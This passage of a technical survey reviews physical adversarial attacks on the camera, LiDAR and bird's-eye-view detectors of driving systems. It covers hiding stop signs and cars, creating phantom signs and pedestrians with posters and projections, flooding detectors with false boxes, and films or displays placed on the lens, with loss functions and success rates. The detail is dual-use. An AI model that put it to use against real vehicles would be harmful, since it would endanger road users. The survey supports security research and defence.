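| Model tested | Patch of random colours | Patch trained on YOLOv5s | Patch trained on all three YOLO versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 3.1 / 40.6 | 9.7 / 31.2 | 77.8 / 25.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 3.2 / 0 | 10.4 / 43.0 | 87.6 / 30.7 |
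| YOLOv5s | 4.2 / 7.1 | 94.6 / 12.2 | 86.3 / 25.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.5 / 14.5 | 47.8 / 46.7 | 56.9 / 45.3 |

A patch trained on YOLOv5s changed the label of only about 10 percent of cars on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. Its double detections on YOLOv4 are a partial success, since a random patch produced none. Its double-detection rate on YOLOv3 was 31.2 percent, but the random patch's rate was higher, so this result is not evidence that the attack transfers.

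Training the patch on all three YOLO versions at once raised its success rates on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 to 77.8 and 87.6 percent. This is useful to an attacker who knows that the system runs one of a few common models but not which one. It doesn't show that the patch works on models it wasn't trained on, because the training now included both. Only Faster R-CNN was still left out of the training, and the success rate on it rose from 47.8 to 56.9 percent. But the patch became less effective on YOLOv5s, where double detections became twice as common.

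### Hiding signs and people

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues developed a disappearance attack that lowered the highest stop-sign probability in any box. The pattern was either a poster that covered the whole stop sign or a pair of rectangular stickers above and below the word on it. They computed both patterns against YOLO v2, filmed the signs while approaching from about nine metres, and ran the same kind of test on Faster R-CNN to measure how well the patterns transferred. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign.

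| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 63.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9 | 40.2 | 58.9 | 18.9 |

The two rows are not directly comparable, because the team used a much higher threshold for Faster R-CNN than for YOLO v2. A higher threshold makes hiding easier, so it probably makes the transfer results look better than they are. The team also gave no figures for an unaltered sign, so the pattern may not have caused all of the misses. The stickers failed most visibly when part of the sign, including some of the pattern, was outside the picture. The poster did not have this problem, because some of its pattern was always in view.

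In 2019 Zhao and colleagues improved the attack by disturbing the detector's intermediate calculations as well as its output. A network processes an image in layers, and each layer computes features, such as edges or shapes, from those of the layer before. Their loss for a stop sign was

α · objectness + β · stop-sign score + γ / D

where D measures how far the features at the sign's position differ from those of an unaltered sign. A large D makes the last term small, so the search favours patterns that change the features early, before they reach the output. They also trained on backgrounds where a stop sign would normally stand, rather than random ones. On YOLOv3, with the camera facing the sign from 5 to 25 metres, the realistic backgrounds raised average success from 31 to 53 percent, and the feature term raised it further to 60 percent.

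Detectors use context, so a stop sign is easier to hide from them in an unusual place. Outdoors, Zhao and colleagues' pattern hid a stop sign on a pole from YOLOv3 in 53 percent of frames. The rate was 76.6 percent without the pole and 92.4 percent for a sign on a pole indoors. Laboratory tests therefore tend to overstate how well a pattern would work at a junction.

Distance also had a strong effect. Averaged over four viewing angles, the pattern succeeded in 89 percent of frames at 20 to 25 metres but 70 percent at 10 to 15 metres, because a detector has more evidence of the sign at close range. When the team drove past at 30 km/h, the pattern succeeded in 72 percent of frames on a straight road and 60 percent at a crossroads.

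To hide people from surveillance cameras' person detectors, Thys and colleagues (2019) printed a pattern on a board for a person to hold in front of the body. While computing the pattern, they pasted it into the middle of each person's box and randomly varied its brightness, contrast and noise to prepare it for printing and for different cameras. They tracked only boxes that the detector still labelled "person". The same restriction weakened Shapira and colleagues' label-switch patch, but it does little harm here because once a box has lost the "person" label, the attacker doesn't need it to acquire another.

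Unlike a board, clothing folds and stretches as its wearer moves. Xu and colleagues (2020) put their pattern on a T-shirt and computed it from footage of moving people to account for these changes of shape. Both teams attacked YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN and tested their patterns on real people. More recent evidence on clothing includes the camouflage tests on YOLO generations 9 to 12 described earlier. Those detectors have no objectness score, so removing that score from the YOLO design has not stopped hiding attacks.

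### Hiding vehicles

A flat patch on a car is visible from only some directions. Many self-driving systems now combine images from several cameras into one map of the surroundings as if seen from above, called a bird's-eye-view representation. A detector uses this map to produce three-dimensional boxes around objects. A pattern meant to hide a car from such a system has to work from whatever direction the cameras view it.

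Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered a whole car with a computed pattern. They rendered each scene twice in a driving simulator, once with the camouflaged car and once without it. They then adjusted the pattern to make the system's internal maps of the two scenes as similar as possible around the car's position, so that later stages of the system would receive little evidence of a car.

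They compared this objective with several others on BEVFormer-base, the model they attacked with full knowledge of its parameters. A lower average precision means a more effective camouflage.

| What the attacker changes | Average precision for the car |
|---|---|
| Nothing (normal paint) | 0.618 |
| Final detection scores | 0.564 |
| Features computed from the camera images | 0.392 |
| Features inside the final detection stage | 0.471 |
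| The whole internal map | 0.612 |
| The internal map around the car only | 0.191 |

Lowering the final scores, the standard method against two-dimensional detectors, had little effect here, and changing the whole map had almost none. Lyu and colleagues attribute the second result to the car taking up only about 3 percent of the mapped area, which lets differences elsewhere obscure the useful part of the gradient. Restricting the comparison to the area around the car removed this noise.

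The camouflage also worked on four other versions of BEVFormer whose parameters the attacker did not use. Average precision fell from 0.721 to 0.285 on one and from 0.514 to 0.381 on the most resistant. The best older camouflage lowered BEVFormer-base's average precision only to 0.559, but this comparison favours the new method because the older patterns were designed for two-dimensional detectors and Lyu and colleagues did not recompute them for this task.

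They then printed the camouflage and stuck it to a full-size Audi. An attack succeeded if a model detected the car in normal paint but not in camouflage. The success rate was 49.6 percent on BEVFormer-base and between 42 and 64 percent on three models that were not used to compute the pattern, two of which had a different design. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the car's true position by at least 0.5, so in some of these successes the model may have detected the car but placed it slightly wrong. Missing a car in about half of the views is still a serious failure. The pattern fits one vehicle's shape, so an attacker with a different type of car would have to compute a new one.

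Paint has little effect on LiDAR, which measures shape. An attacker can instead fool a LiDAR detector by optimising an object's shape. The attacker starts with a surface made of connected points and moves the points a little in each round. A simulated LiDAR scan shows how each movement would change the detector's output, so gradient descent works much as it does for colours. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack of this kind in which the detector missed the finished object 71 percent of the time. With a different loss, the same method produced objects that the detector mistook with high confidence for something else, such as a pedestrian. Both results required full knowledge of the model. A version that used random shape changes without that knowledge had little success once the object was in a real scene.

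In that attack, the object hides itself. Tu and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to an object that, when placed on a car's roof, makes a LiDAR detector miss the car. The sensor still receives laser echoes from the bodywork, but the group of points that the detector has to recognise as a car now also includes echoes from the object.

### Near-infrared patterns on signs

A projected pattern leaves no trace on the sign once the attacker switches it off. Zimmer and colleagues used near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many camera sensors record. Some car cameras have no filter against it because a filter would reduce their performance in the dark. The projected pattern of light and shadow changes the sign's colours only in the camera image.

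Zimmer and colleagues moved small squares of the pattern at random, queried the model for its scores and kept a change only if it lowered the margin for the chosen goal. This method does not need the model's gradient, and the number of queries is a rough measure of difficulty. In the table, the first two columns of numbers come from digital tests under the dimmest simulated light. The last two give the percentage of video frames from a moving car's camera in which the attack succeeded.

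| Goal | Digital success | Average queries | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as the lowest limit | 96.1 | 128 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Speed limit read as the highest limit | 99.9 | 28 | 93.7 | 90.0 |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 76.4 | 376 | 96.3 | 84.5 |
| Any sign read as any other | 95.1 | 68 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Sign hidden | 100 | 3 | 79.8 | 85.7 |

Hiding was far easier than any kind of relabelling in the digital tests, but no easier in the tests on a moving car. Neither comparison is fair, because the team attacked different kinds of model for the two goals. For relabelling, they attacked a classifier that received a picture already cropped to the sign, so the attack didn't have to preserve a detection box. For hiding, they attacked detectors. The digital hiding figures come from YOLOv8, which the team had trained to recognise nine kinds of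 sign and which reached a mean average precision of only 64.9 percent without any attack. Pushing a low-confidence detection below the threshold may take little effort.

The success of attacks on classifiers depended on the labels involved. Changing one speed limit into another was easier than turning a stop sign into a speed limit, probably because speed-limit signs look alike. Success also depended on the set of signs. The stop-sign attack succeeded up to 98.5 percent of the time on American signs, which had fewer classes.

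Bright surroundings also limit these patterns by washing out the projected light. The team ran its stationary outdoor tests at about 1,000 lux, which is typical of an overcast day and much dimmer than sunshine.

### Which goal is harder?

The fairest comparisons use the same detector for both goals. In the digital attacks of Chow and colleagues, the attacker could change every pixel of the image, so the pattern's size and position did not differ between goals. The group's later paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, reports how often five detectors gave objects the label the attacker had chosen. When this was the label the detector had considered least likely, the attack succeeded less than 80 percent of the time, although nearly all objects lost their correct label. Removing the correct label was therefore easier than replacing it with a particular new one.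 The success rate was higher when the attacker chose the detector's second choice.

This suggests that the label-switch patch succeeded partly because "bus" is a likely second choice of label for a car. Its 94.6 percent result is good evidence that relabelling can be reliable between similar classes, but weak evidence that the same method could get a car labelled as a pedestrian.

Relabelling also seems to transfer less well than hiding. In one example from the same paper, a hiding attack computed on the detector SSD300 worked perfectly on its larger relative SSD512. An attack aimed at the least likely label instead produced several false objects on SSD512, and one aimed at the second most likely label failed. This is only one image, but the result agrees with the low transfer of the label-switch patch. A plausible explanation is that hiding an object from an unfamiliar model only requires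 disrupting recognition, while relabelling it requires pushing that model towards the same wrong class as the first.

Hiding attacks can also fail to transfer between detectors. When Zhao and colleagues tested their hiding patterns outdoors on other detectors, those computed on YOLOv3 mostly succeeded in less than 20 percent of frames, while those computed on Faster R-CNN succeeded in 58 to 78 percent. The model used to compute the pattern can therefore matter as much as the goal.

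Studies score attacks differently, which makes their results harder to compare. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) cites a hiding attack that counts as successful only if every box in the image disappears. Eykholt and colleagues required only the stop sign to disappear, and Shapira and colleagues counted a car's label as switched even if the detector still reported it as a car as well.

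Hiding an object is generally easier than giving it a particular wrong label, especially one unlike the true label. An attacker can hide the object by weakening any part of the detection, but a chosen label requires the detector to assign high confidence to the wrong class. The gap is much smaller, and may disappear, if any wrong label will do. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) computed hiding, relabelling and phantom attacks against the same YOLOv5 sign detector, using a separate loss for each. They then tried two of these, hiding and untargeted relabelling, on the sign-recognition system of a 2021 production car, and both succeeded.

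## How does an attack make a system see an object that is not there?

In a phantom-object attack, the attacker has to add a purpose-made object such as a poster, change how a wall or road looks, or send a false signal into the sensor. The target does not exist, so the attacker cannot put the perturbation on it, as they could to hide or relabel a real stop sign.

This attack can be easier to carry out because it has no target object. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that hiding an object usually requires physical access to it. To create a phantom, an attacker needs only a place where the car will pass. Even so, researchers were slow to try it on cameras. Modas and colleagues compared ten physical attacks on cameras in their 2020 survey, and only the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues added an object. The survey's other phantoms came from devices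 that send sound, radio waves or laser pulses into a sensor.

### The objective

In the notation used for hiding, the attacker has created a phantom of class t if

o(b) · c(b, t) ≥ τ for at least one box b where there is no such object,

and t has the highest class score in that box. On a blank wall both scores start close to zero. Raising their product directly is then slow, because a small objectness score shrinks the gradient of the class score and the reverse. Attackers therefore usually treat the two separately.

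Eykholt and colleagues made a detector see a nonexistent stop sign in two stages. They first raised a box's objectness above 0.2, then raised its stop-sign score. The detector kept any box whose objectness multiplied by its class score reached 0.1, so a stop-sign score of just over 0.5 was enough. As in their hiding attack, they varied the position at random in each round.

Zhao and colleagues combined the two scores in a sum. For the box b at the poster's position, they minimised

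(1 − o(b)) + β · Σ (c(b, k) − y_k)²

where the sum runs over all classes k, and y_k is the score the attacker wants for class k, high for "stop sign" and low for everything else. The poster moves through the picture as the camera moves, so they worked out afresh for each image which of the detector's boxes to attack.

Wang and colleagues used the detector's training loss with a false list of objects, much as Chow and colleagues had done. Wang's list contained only an invented vehicle at the poster's position. The team also blanked out the real vehicles in the training images, because the loss averages over all objects and the real ones would have diluted the gradient for the false one.

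### Stickers and posters that mean nothing to people

The creation stickers of 2018 carry an abstract pattern meant to make a detector report an object that is not there. Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies to a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from up to about three metres away. The object detector YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of the frames, depending on the video.

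These figures probably overstate the attack's success. Several stickers were in view at once, which gave the detector several chances per frame to make the error, so the rate for a single sticker may be lower. The threshold of 0.1 also helped the attack, because a box that only just met both of the attacker's aims would fail at YOLO v2's default of 0.25. On the other hand, the team called the results preliminary and had spent much less time on these stickers than on its hiding attack. It found them more sensitive to size, surroundings and camera movement, and suspected that it had simulated too few viewing conditions.

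A year later, Zhao and colleagues made a phantom stop sign that worked from much further away. Their poster was 60 centimetres square and targeted YOLOv3, which detects large, medium and small objects in separate parts of its output. They attacked the part for small objects, which is the easiest to fool because it has the fewest pixels to work with. From nearby, only the centre of the poster looks small, so they computed two patterns, one inside the other. The search adjusted the whole poster when it appeared small in the image and only the centre when it appeared large.

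On a cloudy day, the detector reported a stop sign in more than 98 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres, at every angle up to 60 degrees. With the camera facing the poster, the rate stayed above 80 percent out to 25 metres. In sunshine, the rate dropped quickly beyond 15 metres because the print reflected light. Zhao and colleagues also put the poster on a stick at the roadside and drove past at 30 km/h. The attack succeeded in 76 percent of frames on a straight road and 78 percent at a crossroads.

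A phantom object is most likely to be detected at close range, where the camera can resolve the pattern, whereas an attack that hides a sign is most likely to fail there. Phantoms are therefore more dangerous than their average success rate suggests, because a car that detects a stop sign ten metres ahead may brake at once.

The posters also worked on some detectors that Zhao and colleagues had not used to compute them. The table gives the percentage of frames in which a detector reported a stop sign that was not there.

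| Detector tested | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 51.8 | 48.2 |
| SSD | 0 | 8.4 |
| R-FCN | 20 | 47.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | 2 | 56.2 |

Outdoors, hiding patterns computed on the same model fooled Mask R-CNN in only 9 percent of frames, compared with 56.2 percent for the phantom. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes real ones hard to hide and false ones easy to create. Sensitivity can't be the whole explanation, because the same detector almost never reported the phantom indoors. Context probably matters as well. Stop signs are expected at a roadside, and that setting seems to make the detector more likely to report both real and false ones.

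### Projections and billboards

Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev showed a car an ordinary picture of a person or a road sign instead of an optimised pattern. A driver who noticed the picture would recognise what it depicted and know that it was not real.

Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) argued that nobody had yet seen attacks on perception systems outside research because an attacker risked being identified. This was part of their reason for using projectors and internet-connected billboards, which leave no sticker behind. An attacker can use a projector from a distance and can break into a billboard without being there.

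Later that year, *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, reported tests on two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630. The Tesla was tested with two generations of hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3, then the latest. The Mobileye is an add-on device that alerts the driver but does not control the car, according to *MobilBye* (2019), an earlier study of attacks on its camera.

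| System | What the team displayed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model X, HW 2.5 | A pedestrian projected onto the road at night | The car braked, slowing from 29 to 23 km/h |
| Tesla Model X, HW 3 | A stop sign in a billboard advertisement for half a second | The car stopped in the road |
| Mobileye 630 | A projected speed-limit sign | The device showed the driver the wrong limit |

*Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the billboard test in more detail. The team inserted a stop sign into the upper left corner of nine consecutive frames of a YouTube advertisement. They played it on a 42-inch television on a campus road because they did not intend to hack a real billboard. The Tesla approached on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and stopped in the middle of the road. This shows that the attack can cause a stop, but one run is too few to estimate how often it would.

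The time a picture must stay visible is better documented. According to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla and an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye. The Tesla was tested under easy conditions, with a stop sign projected onto a white screen two metres in front of the car. A small sign on a distant billboard could need more time. A brief display may still have a lasting effect if the car remembers signs that are no longer in view.

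Tesla replied that Autopilot is meant for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over. The team answered that many drivers don't use it that way. Even an attentive driver could only correct the car after it had begun to brake, and might never have noticed the picture that made it brake.

### Both kinds in one experiment

In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared computed patterns with ordinary pictures as attacks on the same three research detectors, which turn images from a car's cameras into three-dimensional boxes. The poster measured two metres by four and lay flat on the road, 7 to 10 metres from the car. One version showed a photograph of a real vehicle. Another, which they call AdvRoad, carried a computed pattern that looks like road surface, so that people would overlook it.

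The posters were pasted into recorded driving scenes, and an attack counted as successful if the model reported an object within two metres of the poster's centre. ResNet-50 and Swin-T are networks that a detector can use to extract features from images. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Detector | Random pattern | Picture of a vehicle | Road-like pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 |
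| BEVDet, Swin-T | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-T | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 |
| BEVFormer, Swin-T | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 |

With no poster, the rate never exceeded 1.5 percent, so chance and nearby real vehicles explain very little. A flat photograph of a car often produces a phantom, even though the photograph lies on the ground and the camera views it at a shallow angle. The computed pattern produced phantoms more often than the photograph on every model, but the margin varied widely between models.

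Some of that lead comes from choosing a pattern for each scene. Wang and colleagues first trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into patterns that look like road and also fool the detector. They then searched its outputs for the one that worked best in each scene. Without this second step, success on BEVDet with ResNet-50 dropped from 62.6 to 23.4 percent, below the 30.4 percent for the photograph. An attacker who puts one disguised poster on an arbitrary road might therefore do no better than one who uses a photograph of a car.

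The disguise also lowers the attack's success rate. An earlier poster by some of the same researchers, with no restriction on its appearance, succeeded 91 percent of the time on BEVDet, but it was conspicuous and used a single fixed pattern. After the team trained the detectors on images containing that poster, its success rate fell below 2 percent, compared with about 20 percent for the road-like patterns after similar training.

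For a physical test, the team printed one road-like poster on banner fabric. The detector reported a phantom in 49.4 percent of frames in sunlight, 28.3 percent in shade and 19.5 percent indoors. Wrinkles and partial covering made only a moderate difference. The team had trained the detector for its own camera, so these figures do not carry over directly to any production car.

### Is a picture of a pedestrian an adversarial attack?

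Under a strict definition, projecting a life-sized image of a person onto a road is not an adversarial attack. Modas and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as one that changes a model's decision while changing the signal by no more than a set amount. The limit is meant to keep the meaning of the scene the same, so that only the model's answer changes. The projection changes the scene a great deal, and people would also answer "a person" if asked what the picture shows, so the detector has recognised the depiction correctly.

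A car's perception system is meant to detect what is on the road, not what a picture shows. If a picture of a pedestrian makes it report a pedestrian, the output is just as wrong as a detection caused by an abstract sticker, because no pedestrian is there. The attack therefore belongs among the phantom attacks.

The distinction still matters because abstract stickers and pictures exploit different weaknesses. An abstract sticker works because the network relies on different features than people do, so a network with more human-like features would resist it. The same improvement would do little against a good picture, and might even make the detector recognise it more reliably. In the extreme case, a picture could produce exactly the same pixels as a real pedestrian, and no detector that works from one image could tell them apart. Pictures also require no access to the model and no computation.

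The two kinds are not sharply distinct. Zhao and colleagues found that raising the score for a class such as "clock" can make the search produce a recognisable clock. The 2022 lottery advertisement, which had a speed-limit sign worked into a winning number, falls somewhere in between, because people can see the sign's shape but read it as part of the advertisement.

To reject a picture, a system needs evidence beyond the object's appearance. Depth is the obvious candidate, because a pedestrian projected onto the road is as flat as the road. Charlie Miller, then in charge of autonomous-vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, told WIRED that LiDAR would not have been susceptible, because it measures distance and is unaffected by the image on a billboard. Nassi and colleagues did not test any vehicle with LiDAR.

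Miller's argument is convincing for pedestrians and cars but weaker for road signs, because a real stop sign is also flat. A depth sensor would find a solid surface whether the object was a real sign or a poster on a stick, and only the camera can see the lettering that makes it a stop sign. A billboard's size and shape might distinguish it from a real sign, but the system would have to check them. The usefulness of depth therefore depends much more on what the phantom imitates than on whether people can recognise it. A depth check would expose both versions of Wang and colleagues' flat "vehicle", but Zhao and colleagues' abstract poster would probably pass.

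Context works better for signs, because a stop sign in the corner of an advertisement or on a cupboard is in the wrong place. Nassi and colleagues built a checking system, Ghostbusters, that combines context with light and depth to decide whether to accept a sign. Context helps little against a poster at a junction, where a stop sign would be normal.

A system also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but according to Nassi and colleagues it gave priority to the camera. Nassi described this as a "better safe than sorry" policy and warned that a car would probably have some accidents if it ignored every object that its other sensors did not confirm. Miller replied that this problem had already been solved in vehicles with LiDAR. Even when sensors agree, the object may not be real. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that sends matching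 false signals to a camera and a LiDAR.

### Floods of false boxes

Phantom objects can also slow a system down. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) created thousands of false boxes so that the detector would take longer to process each image. Earlier attacks such as Daedalus also overwhelmed non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, but were designed to fill the final list of detections with false objects.

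A YOLO network does the same amount of calculation for every image of a given size, so an attacker cannot easily slow the network itself. The time for non-maximum suppression, however, depends on how many boxes pass the confidence threshold. The procedure compares each box it keeps with all those that remain. If no boxes overlap enough to count as duplicates, n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. This growth is quadratic, although Shapira and colleagues call it factorial. An ordinary driving image in their tests had about 80 boxes at this stage, which means at most 3,160 comparisons. With 19,200 boxes, the maximum is about 184 million.

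Their loss has three parts:

L = λ₁ · (average shortfall below the threshold) + λ₂ · (average area of the surviving boxes) + λ₃ · (lost overlap with the original detections)

The first part raises the scores of boxes only to the threshold, so that the search focuses on boxes still below it. The second makes the boxes small, so that they overlap less and stay in the list longer. The third keeps the real objects in the list, so that the attack is harder to notice. Together, the three parts produce one universal perturbation that covers the whole image.

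The first and third parts work against each other, as the results for YOLOv5s on driving images show.

| Perturbation | Boxes to process | Suppression time | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Weaker, preserves real objects | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Stronger, ignores real objects | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

Processing time rises far less than the number of comparisons, presumably because the graphics processor performs many of them at once. The weaker perturbation made the whole process about 45 percent slower. In a test on 15 video clips, the stronger one increased the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from roughly 40 frames a second to 16. But the stronger perturbation also makes the detector lose most of the real objects, so the attack hides objects as well as causing a delay.

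The team tested the attack only on stored images. To carry it out physically, they suggested a translucent patch on the camera lens, which would move the perturbation onto the sensor. A perturbation computed on YOLOv5s did not transfer to YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, which produced 10 boxes or fewer and did not slow down at all. A perturbation trained on all three models together produced more than 11,000 boxes on each.

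Simple limits on processing time or the number of boxes do not remove the problem. A system that stops processing after a fixed time is still left without a result, and if it accepts only a fixed number of boxes, false ones may displace real ones. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) instead trains detectors to withstand such latency attacks on edge devices, the small computers built into equipment such as cameras and cars.

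Newer designs may make this particular delay impossible. In its default mode, YOLO26 has no suppression step to overload and reports at most 300 objects. An attacker could still fill those 300 places with false detections, which would change what the system reports instead of slowing it down.

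## What changes when the perturbation is on the sensor?

A pattern on a camera lens appears in the same part of every picture the camera takes, whereas a pattern on a stop sign affects only that sign. An attacker who reaches the sensor doesn't have to touch anything in the scene. But the attacker can only use what the sensor's optics let through, and one pattern may have to work on objects of any size and in any position.

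### A sticker on the lens

Each point of a distant scene sends light across the front of the lens, which gathers it into one pixel. A small opaque dot on the glass blocks only part of that light and is too close to be in focus, so it appears in the picture as a blurred, translucent blot. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) found in *Adversarial camera stickers* that shrinking the dot beyond a certain point makes the blot more transparent but no smaller. An attacker therefore can't use a sticker to add the fine detail that most digital attacks rely on.

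The effect on the pixel at position (i, j) is close to what graphics software calls alpha blending:

x′(i, j) = (1 − α(i, j)) · x(i, j) + α(i, j) · γ

Here x is the original pixel, γ is the colour of the blot, and α is its opacity, which decreases from the centre to the edge. Where α is 0.4, the blot keeps 60 percent of the contrast between neighbouring pixels and shifts their colours towards γ. It can't create a sharp edge, but it can weaken contrast and shift colours over a broad area.

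The formula for ordinary patches has the same form, with a mask of 1 or 0 in place of α. A lens sticker doesn't need that formula's scaling and rotation because it never moves in the picture. The objects behind it move instead, so the attacker needs a universal perturbation. Li and colleagues chose the dots to maximise

average over images x of class y of [ J( f(x′), y ) − J( f(x′), t ) ]

where J is small when the classifier's output is close to the given label. The first term pushes the output away from the true class y, and the second pulls it towards the chosen class t.

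Most attackers compute a pattern and then try to print it, but Li and colleagues started by printing single dots. They photographed the same scene with and without each dot and fitted the formula to the pairs of photographs. This limited the search to blots they knew how to make, so they only had to search for each dot's position and which of ten colours to use.

In the experiment, a camera with six-dot stickers on it filmed each object from many angles and distances, for 1,000 frames per video. The classifier was ResNet-50, trained on the standard ImageNet photographs.

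| Object | Label the attacker chose | Frames with that label | Frames with the correct label | Frames with another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 548 | 271 | 181 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 522 | 320 | 158 |
| Stop sign | Guitar pick | 605 | 194 | 201 |
| Stop sign | Envelope | 525 | 222 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 427 | 330 | 243 |

The chosen label appeared in 53 percent of frames on average. The sticker may not have caused all of the other errors, because this classifier recognised only 64 percent of unaltered street signs in the ImageNet test photographs. But it never labelled an unaltered keyboard as a mouse or an unaltered street sign as a guitar pick, so the dots must have caused those labels.

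The videos show only a few objects, and the sticker was less effective on a varied set of photographs. In a digital test with six simulated dots, the classifier labeled 36 percent of keyboards as mice and 34 percent of street signs as guitar picks. Ten dots raised the figure for keyboards to about 50 percent, but would have been easier to notice. All these results are for a classifier, not a detector.

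### Hiding one class and sparing the rest

A detector reports many objects at once, and a film on the lens can disturb all of them. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, set out to hide every stop sign from a detector while leaving its other detections intact. A camera that loses everything is easy to recognise as faulty, whereas one that loses only stop signs may seem to work. They used a transparent film with eight blurred ovals and adjusted the ovals' position, size, slant and colour to minimise

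L = w₁ · (objectness × stop-sign score) + w₂ · (overlap with the true box) + w₃ · (change in other classes' confidence) + w₄ · (distance from printable colours)

The first term, which had about three-quarters of the total weight, lowers the confidence that the detector compares with its threshold. In preliminary experiments, minimising only one of the two scores did not work well enough. The second term pushes the predicted box away from the sign's true position, so that any box that still passes the threshold is in the wrong place.

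The third term is meant to keep the film from affecting detection of the other classes. For each of these classes in the image, Zolfi and colleagues compared the detector's confidence with and without the film and penalised any difference. A patch on a sign hardly needs such a term because it covers little besides the sign. The fourth term keeps the colours within the range a printer can reproduce.

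For the physical test, the team put the printed film on a webcam and pointed the camera at a screen playing driving videos. The detector was YOLOv5, the model they had used to compute the pattern.

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed (%) | Other objects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27 | 21.54 |
| Random ovals | 20.57 | 19.27 |
| Plain red | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| Plain cyan | 98.9 | 81.6 |

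The optimised film hid 42.27 percent of stop signs, while the detector still found nearly 80 percent of the other objects. Random ovals hid 20.57 percent of stop signs, so about half of the effect comes from simply having coloured blots on the lens. Optimising the blots doubled that rate and reduced detection of other objects by only about two percentage points more, which is good evidence that the film can be selective. The plain films hid far more stop signs, but they also hid almost everything else.

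The selectivity has limits. Zolfi and colleagues varied the maximum opacity of the ovals in digital tests. At 0.1, average precision was 94 percent for stop signs and 98 percent for other classes. At 0.9, it was 37 percent for stop signs and 70 percent for the others. An attacker who wants to hide more signs therefore has to accept worse detection of other objects and a more visible film.

The pattern also transferred to models not used to compute it. It lowered average precision for stop signs from 94 to 55 percent on Faster R-CNN and from 82 to 57 percent on YOLOv2. The label-switch patch usually had a smaller effect on models not used to compute it. The difference in goal may explain this, and broad smears of colour may also depend less on the details of any one network.

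In most of the filmed scenes, the detector found the stop sign, but very late. The danger of such a delay depends on how much braking distance is left.

Zolfi and colleagues also put coloured films on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With a cyan film, the car's display showed a red traffic light as green, and with a red film, the car did not detect a stop sign. Both films were plain colour filters with no optimised pattern. A cyan filter blocks red light. A red filter makes the white letters of a stop sign look red too, which may be why the car missed the sign. These demonstrations, which had no success rates, show that a production system depended on colour, but they are not evidence that the optimised patch works on a Tesla.

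### A pattern that changes with the scene

A printed film uses the same pattern for every object. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes EvilEye, an attack that replaces the film with a small transparent display in front of the lens. The device uses a second sensor, such as another camera or a satellite positioning receiver with a map of signs, to identify the upcoming sign. It then shows a pattern prepared for that class of sign, and it can switch the pattern off at other times.

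The display shifts the pattern's colours and the lens blurs its shapes, so the camera records an altered pattern. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 pairs of displayed and recorded patterns to predict this change, and optimised the patterns through that network. To compare this approach with a fixed sticker, they drew 1,000 routes of about 100 signs each from a map of real traffic signs. A separate pattern for each kind of sign fooled the classifier more often than one pattern for all of them.

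Because the display adds light, bright daylight weakens the attack. Against a classifier for 17 kinds of traffic sign, where any wrong label counted as success, the attack succeeded in every frame up to 600 lux and in 89 percent at 3,000 lux, roughly noon on an overcast day. Against the detectors YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, it was a hiding attack, and success meant that the detector missed the stop sign. It was almost perfect outdoors up to 600 lux and weaker in brighter light. When the team also dimmed the view of the scene, it worked in direct sunlight.

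Han and colleagues note that an earlier attack, which projected patterns onto the sign itself, had been shown to work only up to 120 lux. A display right in front of the lens loses much less of its light before the camera records it. But the display was tested on model signs three centimetres across, placed close to the camera to imitate real distances, and the tests involved no driving.

### Light projected into the camera

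An attacker can also reach the lens from a distance with a projector. A projector aimed straight at the camera would have to stand in front of a real sign to put a false pattern over it. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) gets around this by using lens flare. A little of the light that enters a lens bounces between its glass surfaces and reaches the image sensor in another place, where it forms a faint spot called a ghost. A projector's ghost contains a small picture, unlike the single-colour ghost of a lamp.

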